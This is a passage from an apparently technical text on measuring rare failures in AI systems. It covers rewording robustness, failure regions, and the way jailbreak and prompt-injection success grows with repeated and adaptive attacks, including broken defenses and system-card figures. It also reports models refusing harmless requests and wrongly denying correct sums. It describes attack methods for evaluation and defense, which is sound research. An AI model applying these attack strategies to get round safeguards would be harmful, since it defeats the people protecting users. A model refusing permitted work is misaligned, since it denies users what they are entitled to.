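min(s₁, …, s_K, s_K₊₁) ≤ min(s₁, …, s_K).

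Testing more wordings of a request can lower its worst score but never raise it, and the same is true of the worst score averaged over requests. The mean score, however, may rise or fall with each new wording. A model tested on 50 wordings will therefore tend to have a lower worst score than an equally good model tested on five, so a worst score means little without the number of wordings tested.

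If scores on different wordings follow a bell curve, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 below and the lowest of eleven 1.59 below. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the standard deviation across wordings was 15.6 points on average. We would therefore expect the worst score to be about 9 points below the mean with two wordings, 18 points with five and 25 points with eleven. With eleven wordings, the worst score was actually 20 points below the mean. Scores can't go below zero, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

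Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough to show reliably how much performance varies. Ten may be enough to estimate the standard deviation, which stabilizes as wordings are added, but ten can't be enough in general to find the minimum performance, which keeps falling until the tester happens to include the worst wording.

Some of the variation may also have causes other than wording. If a model's answers or the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, the worst of eleven runs of the *same* wording will also score below the mean. A tester can measure this baseline gap by running the original wording eleven times and comparing the worst score with the mean. Only the part of the original gap that exceeds this baseline is evidence of sensitivity to wording.

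Most results for newer models are reported in a form that can't be compared with these. For example, the figure Romanou and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over all questions and doesn't use the worst version of each one.

### Rewording tasks for agents

In the most recent large comparison, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents were tested on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They were also tested on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer-service worker who changes bookings and issues refunds. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the other 24 were left out because earlier research had found errors in them.

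GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the way that hurried users type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The prompt-robustness score compares the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks with its accuracy on the originals:

R = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1).

When tasks were reworded, most of the frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because agents have more freedom on GAIA. A customer-service agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading may start the agent on a different web search, and the error then grows with each step. Technical faults caused less trouble than rewording, and most models coped well when tools timed out or returned data in an unfamiliar format.

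Two features of the test make small differences between models hard to interpret. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points. The rewordings can also change how hard a task is. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version is to find the population of Paris, which takes two fewer steps of reasoning.

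The score is also an average, and a perfect score is compatible with failures close to every task that the agent solves. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in their original form and in five rewordings:

| Version | Tasks that the agent fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 and 10 | 80% |
| Rewording 1 | 1 and 2 | 80% |
| Rewording 2 | 3 and 4 | 80% |
| Rewording 3 | 5 and 6 | 80% |
| Rewording 4 | 7 and 8 | 80% |
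| Rewording 5 | 9 and 10 | 80% |

The agent's accuracy is 80% on both the original tasks and the rewordings, so R = 1. But it fails at least one rewording of each of the eight tasks it solved in their original form, and the worst-case failure rate over the six versions is 100%.

More generally, suppose an agent fails a share r of the tasks in every version and the test uses J rewordings. The rewordings produce J·r failures per task on average, and each originally solved task needs only one of them to count as having a nearby failure. The share of all tasks with a nearby failure can therefore be as high as

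min(1 − r, J·r),

while R stays at 1. For an agent that fails 5% of tasks, five rewordings leave room for nearby failures on up to 25% of them.

Capping the score at 1 also hides improvements. If an agent solves 60% of the original tasks and 75% of the reworded ones, its score is 1, the same as if rewording had made no difference.

The tasks in the example might not be switching because of the wording at all. An agent that solves every task with a probability of 80%, whatever the wording, would be expected to fail at least one of six versions for about 74% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of variation separately, by running each original task five times and calculating

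C = the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1. A task that it solves in four of five runs contributes 0.36, and one that it solves in three contributes 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it.

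To measure the effect of rewording, a tester would have to run each wording of a task several times and compare the variation between wordings with the variation between identical runs. Readers could make this comparison themselves if they had a table of results for each task. The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has a column for prompt robustness, but it gives only one score per agent, so readers can't tell which tasks switched between success and failure.

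### Isolated failures and failure regions

When a search finds a failing input, we still don't know whether nearby inputs also fail. The failure may be isolated, so almost any small change to the input makes the system work again. Or it may belong to a failure region, where most small changes produce more failures. The per-input failure probability p(x′) of the failing input x′ is close to 0 for an isolated failure and close to 1 deep inside a failure region.

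A failure region can exist close to an input that almost never fails in random tests. In the linear case of the previous section, if 1% of a clean image's noisy copies fail, the image lies 2.33σ from the boundary. Half of the noisy copies fail for an image on the boundary, and 99% fail for an image 2.33σ beyond it. Every image past the boundary fails, but random noise added to the clean image rarely crosses it.

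A neural network that classifies images can hardly fail at a single isolated point. Its output scores normally change continuously with the input, so if a wrong label scores highest by some margin at one point, it also scores highest at all points close enough. But once colour values are rounded to whole steps, this small neighbourhood may contain no other image. Text is discrete, so only experiments can show whether a language model's failures are isolated.

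In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary requests that make a model use a familiar behaviour in the wrong place, such as refusing a harmless request, answering with computer code that nobody asked for or contradicting a true statement. An adaptive search generated the requests, and a language model judged the answers. The search typically made 15 parallel runs of 5 to 15 rounds, with 360 requests per round, or roughly 27,000 to 81,000 requests for each combination of model and behaviour.

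In the search for unwarranted refusals, real failures made up 100% of the final results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how well the search worked on each model. They are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the search selected results that were likely to be failures.

To see whether the failures were isolated, Murray and colleagues took the 45 highest-scoring requests from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every rewording. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, but it was low in the search for unnecessary mathematics. Rewording reduced the failure rate only slightly, whereas the rate should have dropped to nearly zero if most of the failures had been isolated.

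The experiment shows that failures found by this kind of search are often part of a region, but not that most language model failures are. The search had many more chances to find a failure that occurs with many wordings than one that disappears when a single word changes. The researchers then chose the highest-scoring requests for the retest. Isolated failures may therefore be common but remain undetected.

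An average over 20 rewordings also gives little information about how failures are distributed among them. A 40% failure rate could mean that every rewording fails 40% of the time or that 40% of the rewordings always fail. One detailed example from Murray and colleagues is much closer to the second pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 often denied that simple sums were correct. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was wrong and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers wrote roughly 60 versions of a similar question about 2 + 5 = 7 and asked each one 20 times.

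Two of the versions ask whether 2 + 5 is *not* 7, so "no" can be a correct answer to them. Of the other 58, the model always answered "no" to 32, never to 16, and sometimes to ten. The average is about 64%, but hardly any individual wording has a rate close to that. It is also hard to predict which small changes will cause a failure. The model never said "no" when asked whether it was *true* that 2 + 5 = 7, and always did when asked whether it was *correct*. Putting brackets around 2 + 5 removed the failure, while adding spaces did not.

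The region also included other sums. Haiku 4.5 rejected most sums of small numbers, except along a few lines, such as those where both numbers were equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar but patchier problem. A tester would have found the failure without any search by trying a few sums with the usual wording, but might have missed it completely if every question began with "Is it true that".

Failure regions like these can come from accidental patterns in training data. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all its training data. About 250 training examples taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as one about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also came to reject true premises in questions of the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. These false denials became rarer when the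 researchers trained models with fewer of these examples or added examples about true inventions.

A surface pattern of this kind can cause failures on many different inputs at once. Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logic questions and, without changing their content, rewrote them in a style that Tülu 3 had seen in training tasks with very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became about 70% shorter on average, often a single word without any reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, was hardly affected. In a table with inputs as rows and perturbations as columns, this change would be a column with many failures. An average over random changes will show little of this effect if few of those changes resemble the training pattern.

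The size of a failure region also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. Murray and colleagues ran their main tests without one. When they repeated the search and the retest on Claude models with the system prompts Anthropic publishes for them, the failure rates were much lower, though not zero. A developer who wants to measure a failure region in a finished product has to test the model with the system prompt it will use.

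## How fast does a low failure rate rise when someone keeps trying?

A system that fails on 1% of single tries may fail on 1%, 30% or 63% of its targets within 100 random tries, depending on whether the failures are concentrated in a few targets or spread across many. If the person trying also learns from each response, a failure rate near zero can rise above 90%.

Most of the evidence comes from attacks on language models. A *target* is one thing that an attacker wants the system to do wrong, such as answering a particular harmful request that it should refuse. The attacker's success rate at N tries is the share of targets for which at least one of N attempts makes the system fail. Unlike an average failure rate, it counts a target after one failure, no matter how many earlier attempts the system handled correctly.

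### Random tries

Suppose a random try at a target produces a failure with probability p, and the tries are independent of one another. The system holds on one try with probability 1 − p and on all N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. If every target has the same p, the success rate at N tries is

SR(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of causing a failure, 9.6% of targets fail within ten tries and 63% within 100. After 1,000 tries, fewer than one target in 10,000 has not failed.

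When targets differ, we have to average over them:

SR(N) = 1 − the mean of (1 − pᵢ)^N,

where pᵢ is the failure probability of target i. The average of the pᵢ no longer determines the result. In case A from the first section, where the same 1% of inputs always fail, the success rate stays at 1% however long the attacker continues. In case B, where every input fails on one version in a hundred, 100 random tries break 63% of them. (They don't break all of them because random draws can repeat a version and miss others.)

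In Case B, the chance of causing at least one failure in N tries rises as fast as it can for a given average failure rate. The function (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so any spread in the pᵢ raises the function's mean and lowers that chance. A tester who knows only the average failure rate p can therefore use 1 − (1 − p)^N as an upper limit for random tries, but not for a search.

### Targets of unequal difficulty

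Real targets lie somewhere between these two cases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/(α + β). Beta(0.2, 19.8) has a mean of 1%, like cases A and B, but about half of its targets have a failure probability below 0.1%, and a few have one far above 1%.

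The share of targets that still hold after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N gives another Beta curve with β + N in place of β, so the integral has an exact answer:

1 − SR(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each factor is the chance that a target that has held so far will hold on the next try. After j tries without a failure, the chance that the next try causes one is α/(α + β + j). In the example, this is 1% on the first try, 0.5% after 20 tries and 0.17% after 100. The chance falls because the easy targets have already failed and the remaining ones are hard, not because the attacker is getting worse.

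The power law follows from the same product. Each factor is 1 − α/(α + β + j), and its logarithm is close to −α/(α + β + j) when j is large. The sum of these terms grows like −α·ln N, so

1 − SR(N) ≈ c·N^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share of targets that still hold by 10^(−α), which is 0.63 when α = 0.2. For moderate N, Feng and colleagues get a better approximation by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. In the example, this changes the estimate for 100 tries from 28% to the correct 30%.

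| Tries per target | Case A | Beta(0.2, 19.8) | Same p for all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 71% | practically 100% |

An attacker needs 299 tries to break 95% of targets if every target has the same p, but about 62 million if p varies across targets as Beta(0.2, 19.8).

At large N, growth depends only on the hardest targets. A target with a failure probability well above 1/N has almost certainly failed by then, so those that haven't failed are mostly below 1/N, and α controls how many of these there are. When α is small, many targets have a failure probability near zero, and growth is slow. Feng and colleagues say at one point that risk rises rapidly when α is small, but this contradicts their own formula.

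### What repeated tries did to language models

The power law had already appeared in experiments. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that models should refuse. They sent the model randomly perturbed versions of each request until it gave a harmful answer or had seen 10,000 versions. An automated judge flagged harmful answers, and people reviewed every flagged answer.

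Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in its plain form. The share rose to 41% when each request was tried in 100 perturbed versions, and to 78% with 10,000. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0% on the plain requests to 50% with perturbed versions. A hundred tries on GPT-4o cost about $9 and produced harmful answers to half of the requests.

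Given these numbers, the requests must differ in how likely they are to fail on each try. If every request had the same failure probability, a 41% failure rate at 100 tries would imply a rate above 99% at 1,000. Instead, the share of requests that had not failed fell from 59% at 100 tries to 22% at 10,000. That corresponds to an α of about 0.21, close to the value in the example above.

The failure rate rises from 0.6% to 41% both because there are more tries and because the perturbations themselves can raise the chance of failure on each try. The formula doesn't separate these two causes. To do so, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. With perturbations, 500 tries produced failures on 68% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times as many as plain repetition did, and on 56% for GPT-4o, 22 times as many. When they turned off deliberate randomness in the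 output, repeating an unchanged request produced hardly any additional failures, as we should expect when the tries are nearly identical and so not independent.

A prompt that had produced a harmful answer once did so again only about 20% of the time. That is too often for the original failures to be flukes, but a tester who reran each reported failure just once to confirm it would miss about four in five.

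### Forecasting from a small number of tries

A reliable forecast from 100 tries per target would avoid the need to test every target 1,000 times. Estimating each target's p from its own results and inserting the estimates in the formula gives answers that are too low, because a target with no failures in 100 tries gets an estimate of zero and therefore a forecast of no failures. A target with a true failure probability of 0.2% per try has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 100 tries but an 86% chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

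Feng and colleagues instead count the failures of each target in n tries and fit α and β to all the counts together. Then they start from the success rate they have measured at n and extend it along the power law:

SR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − SR(n))·(n/N)^α.

The tests covered three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same 159 HarmBench requests and two automated judges, for 12 combinations in total. Beta forecasts of the rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one combination, the measured rate at 1,000 tries was 75.2%, while the Beta forecast was 74.3% and the obvious method gave 63.4%. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error was still about 2.9 points.

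Hughes and colleagues had fitted a slightly different curve, −log SR(N) = a·N^(−b), directly to the measured success rates. Their forecasts from 1,000 tries to about 10,000 had an average error of 4.6 points. When the success rate is close to 1, −log SR(N) is almost equal to 1 − SR(N), so this curve agrees with the Beta formula and b corresponds to α.

The Beta forecasts have been good, but under fairly easy conditions. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of the requests had failed by 1,000 tries, so there were plenty of failures to fit. A test with only two or three failures provides very little data for estimating α, and a test with none provides no data. Nine of the 12 forecasts were also too low, by up to six points, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate to err in. Two were too high. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also biased low for the models with the highest final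 success rates.

Studies also disagree about the shape of the distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law, and describes the failure probabilities with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard targets than a Beta distribution, so the share of targets that haven't yet failed would eventually shrink faster than any power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found two groups of targets, one that failed on nearly every try and one that rarely failed, and couldn't represent them with a single Beta distribution. A forecast can also overestimate the success rate. If some targets can't fail at all, the rate levels off below 100%, and more tries on the other targets won't show at what level.

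The judge is another source of error that grows with N. Feng and colleagues' probability p covers the attack, model and judge together, so a false alarm by the judge counts as a success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 tries, 63% of the targets will appear to have failed. For one of Feng and colleagues' combinations of attack and model, the attack success rate at 1,000 tries was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. People therefore have to check the flagged answers when N is large.

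### Rankings can reverse

The ranking of attacks at one try may change with more tries, because the success rate at one try depends mostly on the easiest targets, while its growth depends on the hardest. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of targets and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance per try on every target. The first attack's success rate is ten times as high at one try, but the second attack's cumulative rate overtakes it on the eleventh.

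Feng and colleagues found such a reversal in attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one try, an attack based on random perturbations succeeded less often than a specially trained attack program, but by 15 tries it succeeded more often. At 1,000 tries, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained program.

The same arithmetic applies to different systems facing the same attack. The model with the lower failure rate on one try may fail sooner when an attacker keeps trying, so a comparison should state the number of tries and preferably give results for several different numbers.

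### When the attacker learns from each try

In random testing, the chance of success per try falls as N grows, because only hard targets remain. An adaptive search can make it rise. If pⱼ is the chance that try j succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, then for a single target

SR(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

Suppose an attacker's first try has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each response to raise the chance by 0.1 percentage points on the next try. The probability of succeeding at least once within 50 tries is then 73%, compared with 5% if the attacker learns nothing. Nobody can predict the 73% from a test that used random tries, because it depends on how well the attacker learns as well as on the system.

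After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts to manipulate it, programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that those failed attempts did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

The largest demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested 12 published defenses for language models. Some protect against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and others against *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually using a fixed list of known attacks or a search for attacks that was not tailored to the defense.

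Nasr and colleagues tailored their attack searches to each defense and gave them ample computing power. Most attack success rates rose above 90%. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test and 96% under adaptive search. For two defenses that rely on extra instructions to the model, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. Circuit Breakers, which uses training against known attacks, failed on every HarmBench request. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four detectors that screen inputs for attacks.

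Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defense works. Against one defense, MELON, a search with no information about its design succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. A low failure rate that depends on attackers not knowing the design may rise when someone publishes it.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error probably doesn't explain them. However, the percentages for different defenses aren't comparable, because the researchers tested each defense on its original benchmark. They also wanted to learn whether the defenses could be broken, not how hard it was, so the results give little idea of what an attacker with modest resources would achieve. They concede that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

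### The longer record of broken defenses

Earlier research on image classifiers ran into the same problem. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defenses published at leading conferences. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images didn't help much, because a new search found other changes that fooled it. The exception was adversarial training that runs a new search at every step.

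When a search finds few failures, the result is harder to trust for a language model than for an image classifier. For images, automated searches that take little compute outperform any human attacker, so a standard suite such as the one RobustBench uses is a reasonably severe test. For language models, automated searches are slow and unreliable. Nasr and colleagues gave a selection of scenarios to both their automated search and the participants in a competition of more than 500 people. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, and a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

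Several re-tests in 2026 had similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested defenses for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The attacker knew how each defense worked but had no access to its internals, and could revise an attack for up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's final goal. The average success rate was 91.87% over ten defense configurations for agents that see only the screen, and 91.99% over eleven for agents that also read the page's code. Ten rounds is a small number, so an adaptive attacker doesn't need vast resources to reach high success rates.

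*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a fixed test can overstate the protection a single defense gives. The defense was Llama Guard 3, a program that screens requests and answers, and the protected model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. When HarmBench requests were put to the model directly, Llama Guard reduced the attack success rate from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against one adaptive search, it reduced the rate only from 98% to 97.9%. Against another, the rate fell from 50% to 39.9%.

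Their own defense, which records successful attacks and turns them into rules for later requests, kept more of its protection. The two adaptive searches succeeded against it 17.8% and 7.8% of the time. On two other models, attacks succeeded against this defense between 7% and 11% of the time, but those models were harder to attack even without any defense, with success rates of 15% to 30%.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, also reports partial protection. His defense strips commands out of less trusted material before the model uses it. In a one-shot test on held-out examples, it withstood 94% of attacks, compared with 27% for the unprotected model. In an adaptive test, it withstood 87%. Adaptive search therefore roughly doubled the failure rate, from 6% to 13%, whereas it had multiplied others by fifty.

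We should expect both sets of results to get worse when someone else tests the defenses. In each case the people who built the defense also tested it, and Le and colleagues used other researchers' existing attack programs, which weren't designed to beat their defense. Most of the 12 defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study had looked at least as good when only their developers had tested them. Still, a defense that reduces an adaptive success rate from 98% to 18% is useful, even if a stronger search later raises the 18%.

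### Rates by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish success rates at several values of N in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers and reported that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no results by number of attempts.

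In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The organizers chose attacks that worked on many models. For earlier models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The last column below shows what the formula for equal targets predicts from the rate at one attempt.

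| Model | Attempts | Rate at one attempt | Measured rate | Rate if all targets were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

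All the measured rates are lower than those for equally hard targets, as expected when some targets are harder than others. They are still far higher than the rate after one attempt. For Claude Opus 5, the rate after 15 attempts is about ten times as high.

Only the last three rows come from the same benchmark, so the table doesn't show that progress lowered the rate from 63% to 2%. Comparisons between developers also need some care, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate in that test, and in September 2026 Anthropic called its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the same benchmark.

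These attacks were fixed in advance. For coding agents, Anthropic also reports a test with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from experience. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (about 45), but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). If the scenarios had been equally hard, the same success rate per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 27 of them.

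Counting attempts can also exaggerate an improvement. In the same test of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and they broke 23 scenarios. From that model to Claude Opus 5, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. Adding a program that inspects what the agent reads lowered the figures for Claude Opus 5 to 0.18% and four scenarios.

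Anthropic describes the test as generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. But the test was also lenient towards Claude Opus 5, because it reused attacks that Shade had developed against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. A search run against Claude Opus 5 itself might find more attacks that work.

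Failure rates of zero in system cards need the same caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported a rate of 0% over 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. But attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of cases when it worked through a graphical interface, so a zero in one setting is weak evidence about another. Shade later broke 23 coding scenarios with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and the published rates don't show whether the model had become weaker or the attack stronger.

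### A rate under search is not a frequency in use

It is just as wrong to read a high success rate under search as a sign that a system often fails. The average failure rate in ordinary use is

the sum of q(x)·p(x) over all inputs x,

where q(x) is the share of use that input x makes up. The values of q(x) form the system's operational profile, the distribution of inputs it will meet in use. A search looks for inputs where p(x) is high and takes no account of q(x), so its success rate contains no information about how often users will send such inputs.

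Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 0.6% of plain harmful requests with one try and on 78% after 10,000 perturbed tries. Suppose one ordinary request in 100,000 is of this harmful kind, and users ask it once in plain words. About six requests in 100 million would then lead to a harmful answer of this kind. That rate and the 78% could both be correct for the same model. Which matters more depends partly on whether anyone is attacking it.

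In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting conditions that make a world model's predictions badly wrong, in a setting with no attackers. A world model predicts what will happen if a robot takes a certain action, and the robot can use the predictions to plan. In a simulated pushing task with 12,016 valid conditions, each search had 64 tries. Random search found a severe failure in 10.9% of runs, a standard guided search in 40.6%, and the paper's own guided search in 54.7%.

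We can use the formula for N tries to work backwards from these figures to the share of conditions that produce a failure. If 64 random tries find a failure 10.9% of the time, that share is about 0.18%. Treating the guided search's 54.7% as the result of random tries would give 1.2%, nearly seven times too high, because the guided search made failures easier to find without making them more common.

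Even the 0.18% rate differs from what a user of the robot would see, because it gives every valid condition the same weight, while a real robot may start from some conditions every day and from others never. Shi and colleagues warn that a valid condition need not be a common one, and they don't use their results to estimate how often failures occur. A tester needs a sample of ordinary use to estimate that. The tester still needs this sample after fitting α and β, because the fitted values describe the targets in the test. A forecast based on HarmBench requests, for example, holds only for similar requests.

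## How much can a limited test show about rare failures?

If a system passes every one of a set of independent tests, the 95% confidence upper limit on its average failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that it fails on fewer than one input in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Several methods need fewer tests, but they rely on assumptions about where the failures are or how their probabilities are distributed.

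### Limits from zero or few failures

Suppose a system has an average failure rate r, and a tester draws n inputs independently from its operational profile. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, and so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Setting 3/n to 1/100,000 gives n = 300,000.

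If the true rate were higher than the limit, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero, and a test that finds no failures can't distinguish between these possibilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the limit is 3/2,800, or about one in 930.

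When a test does contain failures, the limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing that few or fewer is 5%. For rare failures, the Poisson distribution gives the following values:

| Failures seen in n tests | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to bound the rate at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.70 million |

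A tester who finds one failure in 300,000 tests therefore can't claim the limit of one in 100,000, and needs another 174,000 tests without a failure to reach it. If the tester fixes the fault, the earlier tests no longer count, because the repaired system is a new system.

Measuring a rate takes far more tests than bounding it. The standard error of a measured rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), so Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million tests. ("Five nines" means 99.999% correct.)

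### Perturbations of the same input are not independent tests

The 3/n rule applies only when the n tests are independent, but robustness tests often reach a large n by perturbing a few inputs many times. A system that handles one version of a question correctly will probably handle the next version too, so the second test adds less information than the first.

Let a test use n inputs with K perturbations each, and mark every trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each mark has variance v = r(1 − r). Let ρ be the correlation between two marks from the same input, and assume that different inputs are independent. Each mark then has K − 1 others that it is correlated with, and the variance of the measured failure rate is

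v/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

With N independent tests, the variance would be v/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that the whole test is worth:

N = nK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

For 100 inputs, 50 perturbations of each and a correlation of 0.3, N is 5,000/15.7, or about 318. If the test has no failures, the limit is 3/318, or about 0.94%, rather than 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

| Correlation ρ | Worth in independent tests | 95% limit after no failures |
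|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 3,356 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 847 | 0.35% |
| 0.3 | 318 | 0.94% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Testing more perturbations of the same inputs hardly helps. As the number of perturbations per input, K, grows, the effective number of independent trials, N, approaches n/ρ, which is 333 here. Going from 50 to 1,000 perturbations per input therefore adds 95,000 trials but raises N by only about 14. Adding new inputs raises N in proportion to the number of inputs, n.

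The 0.94% limit is approximate because the formula matches only the variance, and the probability of seeing zero failures depends on more than that. If we assume that per-input failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the exact limit is 0.39%. The highest limit for any distribution with this correlation is 0.90%, which occurs when all the failures come from a few inputs that each fail on about 30% of their versions. The approximate limit is therefore slightly too high even in that case, and more than twice the exact limit in the Beta case.

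A test without failures can't be used to estimate the correlation, ρ, because every mark is zero and there is no variation to divide into parts. A system that fails on every version of one input in 200 and a system that fails on one in 20,000 versions of every input can both produce a table of 5,000 zeros. The tester has to estimate ρ from other evidence, such as results from an earlier release of the system that failed more often. Without such evidence, the safe choice is ρ = 1, which counts only the inputs and gives a limit of 3%.

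All these limits apply to the average failure rate. The worst-case failure rate could still be 100%. If every input failed on one in a million of its versions, 5,000 random trials would produce no failures 99.5% of the time.

A thousand independent answers to one prompt give a good estimate of that prompt's failure probability but little information about other prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) samples many answers to each of about 90 safety prompts and treats them as independent trials. He warns that shared server conditions could correlate the answers and make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

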